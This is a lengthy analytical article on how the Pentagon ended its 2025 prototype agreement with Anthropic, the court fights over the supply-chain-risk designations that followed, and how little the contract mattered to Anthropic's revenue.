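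Giving in would have had drawbacks for Anthropic too, because some of its engineers were already uneasy about working with the Pentagon, a source told Axios.

### Anthropic's refusal

On 26 February, the day before the deadline, Amodei rejected the Department's terms in a public statement. "We cannot in good conscience accede to their request", he wrote, though he said Anthropic would strongly prefer to keep working for the military with the two safeguards in place. He added that Anthropic had given up several hundred million dollars in revenue by cutting off companies linked to the Chinese Communist Party. That would be more than the July agreement's maximum value of $200 million.

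Amodei also repeated his offer to help with a handover to another supplier so that military operations would not be interrupted. This gave up some of Anthropic's bargaining power, since officials had said a sudden switch would be difficult. Anthropic would keep its models available for as long as the Department needed them, but on the terms it had already proposed, including both restrictions.

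## How the agreement was ended and what the courts decided about it

Hegseth's deadline of 27 February 2026 passed without a deal. By 8 April the Department had cancelled its contracts with Anthropic, according to the federal appeals court in Washington. No termination notice for the prototype agreement is publicly known, so the exact date and legal ground remain uncertain. Two courts later reached opposite conclusions about Hegseth's designation of the company as a supply-chain risk, but neither ordered the Department to resume work under the agreement.

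### Ways for a department to stop buying

The Department could have let Anthropic's agreement run out by finishing the first $2 million of work and agreeing to nothing further before July 2027. That would have been slow, but it would not have required a finding against the company.

An agency can terminate an ordinary contract "for convenience" if it considers this to be in the government's interest, even if the supplier has done nothing wrong. The agency normally pays for completed work and the costs of winding up, but not for the profit the supplier expected to make on the rest. Termination for cause requires a breach, such as a missed delivery, and can leave the supplier liable for the agency's extra cost of buying elsewhere.

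Agencies usually exclude a supplier from future work through suspension or debarment, and the regulations entitle the company to notice and a formal chance to object. A supply-chain-risk designation is a separate power that can keep a company out of subcontracts as well as direct contracts. This mattered here because most of the military's use of Claude ran through Palantir.

The Federal Acquisition Regulation, which contains the standard termination clauses, does not govern prototype agreements, so the two sides write their own terms for ending one. Such agreements usually let the government terminate by written notice and settle what it owes for unfinished work, but the full text of Anthropic's agreement is unpublished. In its appeal brief, Anthropic listed the ordinary tools Hegseth could have used, including termination for convenience. All of them come from the regulation, so the list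 shows how he could have ended an ordinary contract but does not establish what the prototype agreement allowed.

### The orders of February and March

At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, 73 minutes before the deadline, Trump posted his order that every federal agency stop using Anthropic's technology. A little over an hour later, Hegseth posted that he was directing the Department to designate the company a supply-chain risk. He also barred every business that worked with the military from "any commercial activity with Anthropic", a ban that the government later conceded had no statutory basis, and required Anthropic to keep serving the Department for up to six months. Neither post mentioned the CDAO agreement.

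Negotiations continued for several days. On 2 March Michael signed the memorandum that called Anthropic an "unacceptable national security threat", and Hegseth signed the formal determination the next day. On the morning of 4 March Michael sent Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here", adding that he was running out of time. Later that day Anthropic received two notices from Hegseth, one for each statute he had used.

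Michael may have hoped that a late deal would let the Department withdraw the designation. Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California thought the government was negotiating by email while separately punishing the company in public. She found it plausible that officials would have quietly made a deal afterward. Either way, the Department's chief negotiator was prepared to sign a new contract with a supplier that the Secretary had just declared too dangerous to use.

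The Department's chief information officer then issued a memorandum ordering its components to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, by about the start of September. The memorandum also covered defence contractors' work for the Department and required officials to write the restriction into current and future contracts. The district court dates it to 5 March and Anthropic's brief to 6 March.

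### What is known about the cancellation

News reports treated the $200 million contract as cancelled almost immediately. The courts' documents are less clear about what happened to it.

On 8 April the D.C. Circuit appeals court refused to suspend one of the designations. Its order, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), stated that "the Department has canceled its contracts with Anthropic" as a result of Hegseth's determination, but gave no date and cited no document for this. Two weeks later, Anthropic wrote more specifically in its brief that Hegseth had "also cancelled a two-year arrangement" worth up to $200 million. It cited one page of its appendix for this, the same page it cited for the award.

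In California, however, the government opposed a permanent injunction by arguing that Anthropic's federal contracts had not yet been terminated. Lin recorded this argument in August and did not dispute it. She said the contracts were still in place because of her March injunction, which had restored the situation that existed before Trump's and Hegseth's orders.

The government may have been referring mainly to contracts with other agencies. Or the Department may have cancelled the agreement in March and then treated the cancellation as suspended because of Lin's injunction. It may also never have sent a separate termination letter because it considered the designation sufficient. Hegseth's notice imposed "all" the exclusions available under one of the statutes on "all" of Anthropic's products, with immediate effect. Those exclusions include removing a supplier from existing contracts. On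 19 March the Department told the appeals court that Anthropic "may not provide its products or services to the Department".

On this last explanation, Anthropic could no longer carry out new work under the agreement from 4 March, whether or not the agreement was formally cancelled. However, the word "also" in its brief suggests that the agreement was cancelled separately, and the appendix page may describe that cancellation. The award record that HigherGov republishes lists no change after August 2025, so it does not settle the question.

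The Pentagon most likely cancelled the contract on the ground of the designation. The appeals court described the cancellation as a result of the designation, and Anthropic listed it among the designation's effects in its brief. In his memorandum, Michael did not accuse the company of breaking its contract. Termination for convenience also seems unlikely, because Anthropic complained in the same brief that Hegseth had ignored the option of "using standard procurement tools to cut contractual ties".

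Both statutes concern procurements, and a prototype agreement is not an ordinary procurement contract. Anthropic could have argued that the designations did not cover the agreement, but in its brief it treated its exclusion from Department work as complete.

### The two designation statutes

Congress passed the older statute, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, after a foreign intelligence service used malware on a USB drive to get into the Department's classified networks, according to the national security law site Lawfare. The newer one, 41 U.S.C. § 4713, is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which Congress passed with the Russian software company Kaspersky and the Chinese telecommunications firms Huawei and ZTE in mind. Anthropic told the appeals court that, to its knowledge, the government had never before designated a company under § 4713.

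| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| What the exclusion covers | The Department's national security systems | Software, information technology services and other listed products |
| Risk | An adversary may sabotage or otherwise subvert a system | Sabotage, extraction of data or other manipulation |
| Advance notice to the company | Not required by the statute | Notice and 30 days to reply, unless national security is urgently at stake |
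| Court that reviewed it | District court in California | D.C. Circuit |
| Outcome | Unlawful, 27 August 2026 | Upheld, 25 September 2026 |

A § 4713 designation can also lead to a company's exclusion from the whole federal government, through a council of agencies that includes the Department.

Both statutes require the Secretary to determine that "less intrusive measures are not reasonably available". The ordinary ways of ending a contract therefore mattered in court, because if the Department could cancel its agreement and ask Palantir to replace Claude, it had to explain why that would not be enough to protect it.

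Anthropic filed two cases on 9 March because the 2018 Act sends challenges to the D.C. Circuit, as Lawfare explained, while the company's other claims belonged in a district court. It asked the D.C. Circuit to review the § 4713 determination (Anthropic, 2026). It challenged the § 3252 designation and the orders of 27 February in a district court in California.

In both cases, Anthropic wanted the courts to remove the designations, which would have let it compete for government work again. It did not sue for breach of the prototype agreement or ask for a right to be hired. It told the appeals court that if the two sides could not agree on how to work together, "then they should not work together".

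### The injunction in March and the refusal in April

Lin ruled first, on 26 March, in the Northern District of California. Her *Preliminary Injunction Order* stopped the agencies from "implementing, applying, or enforcing" the measures before her while the case continued. It did not require the Department to use Claude or prevent it from lawfully switching to other suppliers. The Department also kept every lawful option it had on 27 February, which would have included any right to terminate the prototype agreement under its terms.

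If the Department cancelled the agreement only to carry out Hegseth's post or the § 3252 designation, the injunction arguably reversed the cancellation temporarily. But the injunction did not affect the separate § 4713 designation, which by itself barred Anthropic from supplying the Department.

Anthropic had asked the D.C. Circuit to suspend that designation, and on 8 April the court declined. The three judges compared the harm to each side without deciding the legal questions, which they called "novel and difficult". They accepted that Anthropic would probably suffer some financial losses it could never recover. But a suspension would make the military continue dealing with "an unwanted vendor of critical AI services" during a war, which they considered "a substantial judicial imposition on military operations".

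They gave several reasons why the Department might not want to continue. Anthropic had definitively refused to allow uses that Hegseth now considered essential. The Department relied on the company for regular updates to a model with built-in safeguards, and the two sides had recently disagreed about whether existing terms permitted certain military uses. Amodei had also accused the Department of "straight up lies".

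These are good reasons to choose another supplier. Most of them have little bearing on whether Anthropic might sabotage a military system, a question the judges left for their final decision. The judges did note that the Department's action had not stopped contractors from using Claude in work for other customers, although Hegseth's post of 27 February had claimed a much wider ban.

After the refusal, Anthropic had an injunction against one designation but remained excluded under the other. The D.C. Circuit heard arguments on 19 May. On 4 June Anthropic told the court that it had received the Department's decision on a request to reconsider, according to the docket in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, an entry in Clearinghouse, an online collection of court cases. The Department evidently kept the designation, since the litigation continued. Later that month the court joined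 a second petition from Anthropic to the first.

### Judge Lin's judgment of 27 August

Lin gave her final judgment six months to the day after the orders. She ruled that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, denied it a fair chance to respond, and misused § 3252. She wrote that the statute was about covert acts and hacking, not "overt, public positions regarding contract terms." Anthropic had similarly argued to the appeals court that a real saboteur would have accepted the Department's terms without complaint and done the damage secretly.

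The Department's account of the danger also changed during the case. On 17 March Michael told the court that Anthropic might shut off or alter Claude during an operation. A week later his second declaration dealt only with the risk from updates. By the summer the government was arguing that Anthropic might deliver a "poisoned" new model. Lin pointed out that the government's lawyers had not explained why the Department's own tests would miss a problem.

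The government would have had an easier case if Hegseth had only cancelled the agreement, because courts give the government more freedom when it acts as a buyer than when it regulates the public. Even as a buyer, it may not end a contract simply to punish a supplier's speech on a matter of public concern. Lin refused to apply the more lenient test for government buyers because a government-wide ban and a boycott by military contractors went far beyond ending a contract. She added that the government would have lost under that test anyway.

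At the hearing, Judge Lin asked whether the government could terminate a contract solely to stop criticism of the president. The government's lawyer would not say yes or no. Lin later wrote that, under settled law, the government could not do so.

The Department argued that ordinary contract powers would not have been enough, because they did not deal adequately with Anthropic as a subcontractor. This was a serious point, since cancelling the CDAO agreement would have left Claude on Palantir's platforms. Lin answered that Michael's memorandum had not mentioned this problem, and that the procurement rules already restrict subcontracts with debarred companies. But the rule she quoted exempts commercial off-the-shelf products, and some versions of Claude might qualify, so it may have been less useful to the Department than she suggested.

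Her judgment protected Anthropic's eligibility for government work, but she did not decide whether the company had a property right in its existing contracts. She also did not order the Department to perform or pay for any part of the prototype agreement. The Department remained "undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice", and the relief did not stop it from lawfully terminating its contracts with Anthropic.

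### The D.C. Circuit's decision of 25 September

Four weeks later the appeals court rejected both of Anthropic's petitions by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), and Judge Neomi Rao joined it. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority held that the Department had "ample support" for concluding that continued use of Claude by the Department or its contractors created a national security risk covered by the 2018 Act. Clearinghouse quotes the majority's finding that Hegseth "did not transgress any limits on his authority" under the Act or the Constitution. The majority considered it his job to weigh the risks of a new technology.

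Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. Clearinghouse summarises her as arguing that Anthropic "did fall within" the Act's definition of a supply-chain risk. This is almost certainly an error for "did not", since the majority ruled against Anthropic because it found that the Act covered the risk.

The decision left the § 4713 exclusion in force, so Anthropic was still barred from work for the Department. It did not overturn Lin's judgment, which still protected Anthropic from the other designation and the February orders. But that judgment could not return the company to the Department's supply chain.

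### Why the courts reached different results

The courts were applying different statutes. Section 3252 requires a risk from "an adversary", and Lin thought it absurd to treat an American company as one for being stubborn in negotiations. The definition in the newer statute, § 4713, doesn't mention an adversary and includes manipulation as well as sabotage. A court could therefore find that § 4713 covered Anthropic's influence over future versions of Claude even if the company was not an adversary.

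The wording cannot explain the whole disagreement, because both courts also considered free speech. Lin relied on the insults in Hegseth's post, the references in Michael's memorandum to Anthropic's press statements, and the timing of the orders, which came a day after Amodei's public refusal. The appeals court attributed the designation to the company's rejection of contract terms rather than its speech, according to Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026). The rejection and the speech were hard to separate because Amodei had refused the terms and defended his refusal in the same public statement.

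Lin had evidence that the Department had recorded no supply-chain concern about Anthropic before March 2026, although the restrictions were not new. This counts against the Department's explanation, because if the restrictions themselves created the danger, the Department had tolerated it for a long time. The government could reply that the danger increased once Hegseth wanted to use Claude more widely and Anthropic definitively refused.

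The courts also differed on urgency. Section 4713 normally gives a company 30 days to respond, but Hegseth used the exception for urgent national security needs. Anthropic argued that he could not claim an emergency while ordering the military to keep using Claude for up to six months. The phase-out makes it hard to see why the Department could not have given Anthropic the 30 days, though it does not prove that the danger was invented, because removing a widely used system overnight can also be dangerous.

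The appeals court accepted the claim of urgency, as Samuel Morse explains in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026), an article for Lawfare. Lin, applying the constitutional right to due process, found no emergency. She relied partly on the D.C. Circuit's own ruling from nine days before hers, which required notice before the government labelled a company a "Chinese military company".

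Neither court had to follow the other. The D.C. Circuit's rulings do not bind a district judge in California, whose decisions are appealed to the Ninth Circuit. The government had appealed Lin's March injunction to the Ninth Circuit, but both sides asked it to wait for the D.C. Circuit's ruling.

### The removal of Claude and the request for a rehearing

The Department's 180 days ran out at the start of September. About a month later, the BBC reported that the Department had stopped using Anthropic's products. In practice, the Department therefore changed suppliers about seven months after the exclusion.

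That report may not describe every part of the Department. Lin noted news accounts from April that the National Security Agency, part of the Department, had begun deploying Mythos, a newer Anthropic model with strong cybersecurity abilities. Anthropic had offered the model to government partners for defensive work, and Amodei had discussed it with White House officials on 17 April, but none of this revived the CDAO agreement.

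On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gave the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of hostility or bad motive, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). It also argued that Hegseth had skipped the notice Congress required, and that the ruling conflicted with Lin's. Anthropic warned that American firms could be punished for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*.

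The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group that had supported Anthropic in court, raised a similar concern in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). It thought the ruling widened the range of conduct that could make a company a supply-chain risk and left contractors less certain of their position. A supplier that wants to keep a restriction on its product now has to consider whether insisting on it could mean losing more than the contract under discussion.

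Full-court rehearings are rare, but Morse thought one likely here. He pointed to three major cases since 2018 in which the D.C. Circuit had reversed rulings that favoured the executive branch. His article appeared on 20 November, and no decision on the rehearing request had been reported by the start of December.

A victory for Anthropic would remove the remaining exclusion and let the company compete for Department work, but it would not require the Department to buy anything more under the July 2025 agreement.

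## How much military revenue mattered to Anthropic

Anthropic did not need the Pentagon's money to develop its models. If the Department had spent the full $200 million evenly over two years, the payments would have made up about 1.8% of the company's revenue in the third quarter of 2025 and about 0.15% a year later. Sales connected with other defence work were probably worth more than the agreement, and the supply-chain-risk designation threatened those sales and some of Anthropic's ordinary commercial business.

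PC Gamer suggested that Anthropic had turned to the military to help fund its models. This is plausible, because such models cost billions of dollars to develop, and for most of its history the company spent far more than its customers paid it.

### What frontier models cost

Most of the money goes on computing. To train a model, a company runs thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, adjusting the billions of numbers that determine how the model responds. Its researchers also run many smaller experiments, some of which fail. The company pays for all of this before it can sell the model.

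Once the model is on sale, the company must pay for more computing to answer users' requests, a process called inference. This cost rises with use. An agent that works on a task for an hour needs far more computing than a chatbot answering one question. The company must also pay the researchers and engineers who build and maintain the models.

Anthropic disclosed its costs in October 2026, when it filed to go public, and added third-quarter results a week later in its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Franzen (2026) reports in *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* that the company spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, nearly four times as much as a year earlier. It also spent $3.15 billion on staff and $3.17 billion on sales, marketing and partnerships. It had an operating loss of $693 million, on revenue of $16.3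 billion and operating expenses of about $17 billion.

In the third quarter, expenses rose to $17.5 billion and the operating loss was $567 million. According to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, Anthropic attributed the loss mainly to $5.0 billion of computing rented at short notice, which cost much more than capacity under its long-term contracts, and $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for matching donations.

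By November, Anthropic had committed to spend about $895.4 billion, almost all of it on computing and infrastructure, including $121.3 billion on Google's cloud. One equipment lease alone will cost about $125.2 billion over five years, or $69 million a day, so the Pentagon agreement's full $200 million would cover less than three days of it.

Investors had supplied most of the money for Anthropic's growth. Its chief financial officer, Krishna Rao, gave the figures in a sworn declaration in March 2026 for the lawsuit against the Department, quoted in The Times of India's *Anthropic takes US government to court*. Anthropic had raised more than $60 billion from investors and earned more than $5 billion since it began selling its models. It had spent more than $10 billion on training and inference. Rao wrote that even AI companies with strong sales "cannot yet self-fund the required infrastructure".

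Anthropic's finances improved soon afterwards. In the first half of 2026 its operations brought in $3.93 billion more cash than they used, although Franzen notes that payment timing accounted for part of this. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that the company had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit by the end of September.

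In the same filing, Anthropic reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026, but about $72.4 billion of it came from changes in the accounting value of convertible notes and other financing, not from money the company spent. Convertible notes are loans that the lender can exchange for shares. As Anthropic became more valuable, so did the shares it might have to hand over, and accounting rules required it to record the increase as a loss. The net loss is therefore a poor measure of how badly Anthropic needed customers.

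### The agreement as a share of revenue

The agreement had a two-year term, so its $200 million ceiling would average $25 million a quarter. That is 1.8% of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2025, when the agreement began, and 0.15% of its revenue in the same quarter a year later. Revenue grew from $1,382 million to $16,956 million between those quarters.

The Department had legally committed only $1,999,998 at the start, or about $250,000 a quarter. That is 0.018% of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2025 and 0.0015% a year later.

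| Quarter | Anthropic's revenue | Full ceiling, at $25 million a quarter | Initial obligation, at $250,000 a quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| July–September 2025 | $1,382 million | 1.8% | 0.018% |
| January–March 2026 | $4,731 million | 0.53% | 0.0053% |
| April–June 2026 | $11,555 million | 0.22% | 0.0022% |
| July–September 2026 | $16,956 million | 0.15% | 0.0015% |

The figure for January to March 2026 is the first-half revenue that Rijo reports, $16,286 million, minus the revenue for the second quarter.

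At the rate Anthropic was spending on computing in the first half of 2026, $200 million would have covered about four days and $2 million about an hour. Even less would have been available for new models, because Anthropic had to pay for the military work out of the agreement's fixed payments.

The ceiling looked more significant when the two sides signed. Anthropic's revenue in 2024 was $386 million, according to IANS's *AI firm Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO, reports $16.3 billion half-year revenue* (2026), so $200 million was more than half of that year's revenue. In the first half of 2025, revenue was $1.16 billion. At that pace, $25 million a quarter from the Department would have been about 4% of revenue, enough to deserve attention. But Anthropic spent $2.33 billion on computing in those six months, and the full $50 million the Department might have paid over a similar period would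 have covered about 2% of that.

By September 2026, about 250 customers had each brought Anthropic more than $10 million over the previous year, and more than 1,900 had each brought in at least $1 million. If the Department had spent up to the contract's ceiling, it would have paid $100 million a year for two years, well above the $10 million threshold. The initial obligation averaged $999,999 a year over the same two years, just under the $1 million threshold.

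A government customer can also be valuable as a source of steady income. Usage-based sales made up 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, and many customers had made no long-term commitment. Yet the company's infrastructure contracts could require payment for years, even for unused capacity. A large, multi-year commitment from the Pentagon would have reduced that mismatch a little, but the July agreement did not include one.

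### What the agreement might have led to

A small contract can be worth far more than its price if it leads to larger sales or makes other customers and investors more confident. Anthropic had some reason to expect this from its Pentagon work.

#### Production contracts

A successful prototype could have led to a production contract, as Booz Allen Hamilton's work for the Navy did. A tool for use throughout the armed forces would have earned far more than a trial version.

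But Anthropic was still looking for suitable uses when the relationship broke down, and even a very large production contract would have made a modest difference to its finances. One percent of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was about $170 million, close to the $200 million ceiling for the entire two-year agreement.

The Department was also unlikely to give all its business to one company. In June 2026 it announced it would "no longer be single-threaded to one AI provider" (Fortune, 2026). The dispute with Anthropic no doubt influenced that statement, but the Department had already spread its prototype work across four suppliers in 2025.

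#### Sales through defence contractors

Most known military use of Claude came through other companies, and this business was probably worth more to Anthropic than the July agreement. Rao estimated that "hundreds of millions" of dollars in 2026 revenue would be at risk if customers stopped using Claude in their work for the Department but kept using it elsewhere. Anthropic's published revenue totals do not separate government customers from commercial ones, so this estimate is a useful guide to the size of its defence business.

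Taken literally, the phrase covers anything from about $200 million to $900 million. In February, Axios put Anthropic's annual revenue at $14 billion, so defence work might have provided between 1.4% and 6.4% of that. Anthropic went on to earn $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, and the same range would be 0.6% to 2.7% of that total. Defence was a real line of business for Anthropic, but the company could have kept developing models without the revenue.

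The estimate is limited as evidence because Rao was describing revenue that Anthropic might lose over the year, which could include sales it had not yet made. He was also writing in support of a lawsuit in which a larger loss would help his company's case.

These sales also did not depend on the July agreement, because Palantir's arrangement with Anthropic was older and separate. The contractor market gave Anthropic a strong reason to stay on good terms with the Department, but it adds little to the value of the agreement.

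#### Credibility with other customers

A bank deciding whether to trust Claude with confidential records might be somewhat reassured by the Pentagon's choice of Anthropic. Anthropic evidently saw the award as a selling point, since it cited the agreement a month later when offering Claude to the rest of the federal government.

Commercial customers paid attention to Anthropic's standing in Washington. The company told the district court that more than one hundred enterprise customers had expressed concern about the designation. Rao said some companies had become "worried and uncertain about their ability to use Claude" after the Department contacted them.

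However, that concern was about the legal consequences of using Claude. A company might fear losing its own government contracts without having cared whether Anthropic had one. The July award also did little to distinguish Anthropic from its competitors, because Google, OpenAI and xAI received awards with the same ceiling. For a buyer worried about security, Anthropic's Top Secret facility clearance was probably better evidence than the award, because it had required long vetting.

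Anthropic's commercial growth also continued after it lost the Pentagon's approval. By September 2026 its net revenue retention was about 900%, meaning that existing customers were spending about nine times as much as they had a year earlier. Their experience with Claude is a more likely reason for this than an award from CDAO.

#### Investor confidence before the listing

The most serious of these arguments concerns investors, because they were paying for much of Anthropic's computing. When the dispute became public in January 2026, the company was preparing to list on the stock market. Rao warned that "investors withdraw from companies losing customers" and that customers avoid a company that seems unable to raise money. If capital became more expensive, Anthropic could afford less computing, its models would fall behind, and investors would have even less reason to support it.

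He gave two examples of nervousness. A major investor told him that the Department had contacted several of its other portfolio companies to ask about their use of Claude. Another investor forwarded him a market analysis that called the designation a "sanction" and concluded that companies wanting to be federal contractors could not do business with Anthropic.

Both examples concern the designation and the orders of 27 February. The loss of the July agreement does not seem to have troubled either investor. The agreement was worth very little compared with the $60 billion Anthropic had already raised.

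Investors kept funding Anthropic. By October 2026 it had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion of it, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026). On 18 November the company priced its public offering at $83 a share. That price was above the range it had expected and valued the company at $1.5 trillion, according to AP's *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026).

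Anthropic was selling about 956 million of the 980 million shares in its initial public offering (Anthropic, 2026). At $83 each, Anthropic's shares would bring in about $79.4 billion before fees, almost 400 times the Pentagon agreement's ceiling. The offering was the largest ever, according to *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* (Revell, 2026). The appeals court had upheld the designation less than eight weeks earlier.

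The listing shows that Anthropic could raise enormous sums while excluded from the Department's work. Some investors might still have paid more if Anthropic had been on better terms with the government. David Linthicum, a cloud-computing analyst, told Fortune in June that there was certainly "regulatory risk" in such companies. The listing cannot show how worried investors were in early March, before they knew that a judge would suspend the government's broadest measure.

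### The losses Anthropic predicted

Rao's estimate of hundreds of millions assumed that customers would interpret the government's actions narrowly. Defence contractors and others that depended financially on the Department were more likely to fear any connection with Anthropic. If they did, Rao estimated, revenue from them could fall by 50 to 100 percent.

The team then adjusted for how likely each customer was to choose the strictest interpretation. On that basis, Rao wrote, the government's actions "could reduce Anthropic’s 2026 revenue by multiple billions of dollars." The Standard's *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation* also quotes his warning that the damage would be "almost impossible to reverse". At a hearing on 10 March, Anthropic again cited billions in potential losses and asked Judge Lin to act quickly, according to Deccan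 Chronicle's *Anthropic Tells Judge Billions at Stake If US Shuns AI Tool*.

"Multiple billions" means at least $2 billion, which would have been about 14% of the annual revenue Axios had reported for Anthropic in February. Losing that much would have mattered to the company. The estimate of 50 to 100 percent is harder to interpret because it can't be converted to dollars without knowing how much those customers were spending.

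Four days before Anthropic filed the lawsuit, Amodei had written that "the vast majority of our customers are unaffected" by the designation. He was explaining what the designation legally covered, while Rao was predicting what anxious customers might do, so both could have been right. Amodei also wanted to stop customers from leaving, whereas Rao had to convince a judge that many might.

The D.C. Circuit, however, called the harm "relatively contained" when it refused to suspend one of the designations in April. Contractors could still use Claude in their other work, so the narrow end of Rao's range was more likely than the broad end.

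The US District Court for the Northern District of California took a graver view in August, when Lin wrote in a heading in her factual findings that the government's actions "Threaten to Cripple Anthropic". But the D.C. Circuit was reviewing only one designation, while Lin also had to consider the much wider orders of 27 February. Under Hegseth's ban on commercial dealings, Anthropic could have lost customers such as its cloud providers, which also supplied the computing it needed.

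### What happened to sales

Anthropic's revenue rose from $4.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026 to $11.6 billion in the second, the first full quarter after the designation, and to $17 billion in the third. Meanwhile, the Department was moving away from Claude. Fortune reported that it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows off Anthropic's models by mid-June.

The spiral that Rao feared, in which customers and investors drive each other away, did not happen. The D.C. Circuit's description of the harm as contained has therefore proved more accurate than the most pessimistic parts of his declaration.

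Anthropic may have lost revenue despite its rapid growth. Rao's estimate compared its expected revenue with what it would have earned without the government's actions, which nobody can observe. When quarterly sales rise by almost $7 billion, $1 billion of lost orders could go unnoticed. Lin had also suspended Hegseth's ban on commercial dealings by the end of March, so customers had less reason to leave than Rao had expected. The figures don't show what would have happened if the ban had stayed in force.

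Growth slowed to about 47% in the third quarter, but the designation probably did not cause this, because it was already in place during the second quarter, when growth was much faster. Mowshowitz mainly blames disappointing models, stronger competition and customers' objections to Anthropic's data-retention rules. Nolan reports that price cuts and discounts reduced revenue by a further $600 million between the two quarters.

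The Department of Commerce may have done Anthropic some damage separately in June, when it restricted exports of two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic switched them off for all customers to make sure it complied. This affected commercial customers directly, which cancelling the July agreement could not do. The government later lifted the restrictions.

### The contract and the designation compared

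Hegseth cancelled the agreement and designated Anthropic as part of the same dispute, so accounts of the damage often combine the two. The sums involved differ greatly:

| Government action | Business at risk | Possible loss |
|---|---|---|
| Cancelling the July agreement | Prototype work for CDAO | What remained of about $2 million, plus the chance of up to $198 million more |
| Excluding Claude from work for the Department | Palantir's military platforms and other contractors' defence work | Hundreds of millions of dollars in 2026, by Rao's estimate |
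| Barring military contractors from all dealings with Anthropic | Any sales to those contractors | 50–100% of revenue from customers dependent on the Department |

Rao's figure of multiple billions covers Anthropic's whole business and allows for customers who might respond more cautiously than the law required. It is not an estimate of the July agreement's value.

If the Pentagon had only cancelled the contract, Anthropic would have lost a potentially useful relationship with CDAO and a sum too small to affect its plans for new models. Contractors would have had little reason to worry about their own use of Claude. The designation gave Anthropic's customers a reason to reconsider their contracts with it, which is why the company could describe the threat in billions of dollars.

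The revenue lost to Trump's order to civilian agencies is harder to estimate. The order ended the government-wide offer that gave agencies Claude for $1, so the immediate loss was probably small. Anthropic may have hoped that agencies would pay normal prices after the first year, but it had no guarantee that they would.

In its prospectus, Anthropic focused on the wider effects of Trump's order and the designation, warning investors that it "may experience material revenue losses or business disruptions" because of them, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). The company also warned that selling to government agencies carries extra risks, including that the government may change its view of Anthropic or its technology.

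Anthropic also warned that the dispute could cause "significant reputational harm" even if it won in court. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that customers might delay purchases, decide against them or ask for more protection in their contracts. Such demands could be costly without immediately showing up in revenue figures. For example, a customer might insist on the right to leave without penalty if the government imposed another ban.

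Companies list many risks in their prospectuses that never materialise, partly to protect themselves from later shareholder claims. The warning is therefore poor evidence that Anthropic had lost much business. It was also worded more cautiously than Rao's March declaration, in which he wrote that uncertainty was "already inflicting a wide range of challenges and problems" on the company.
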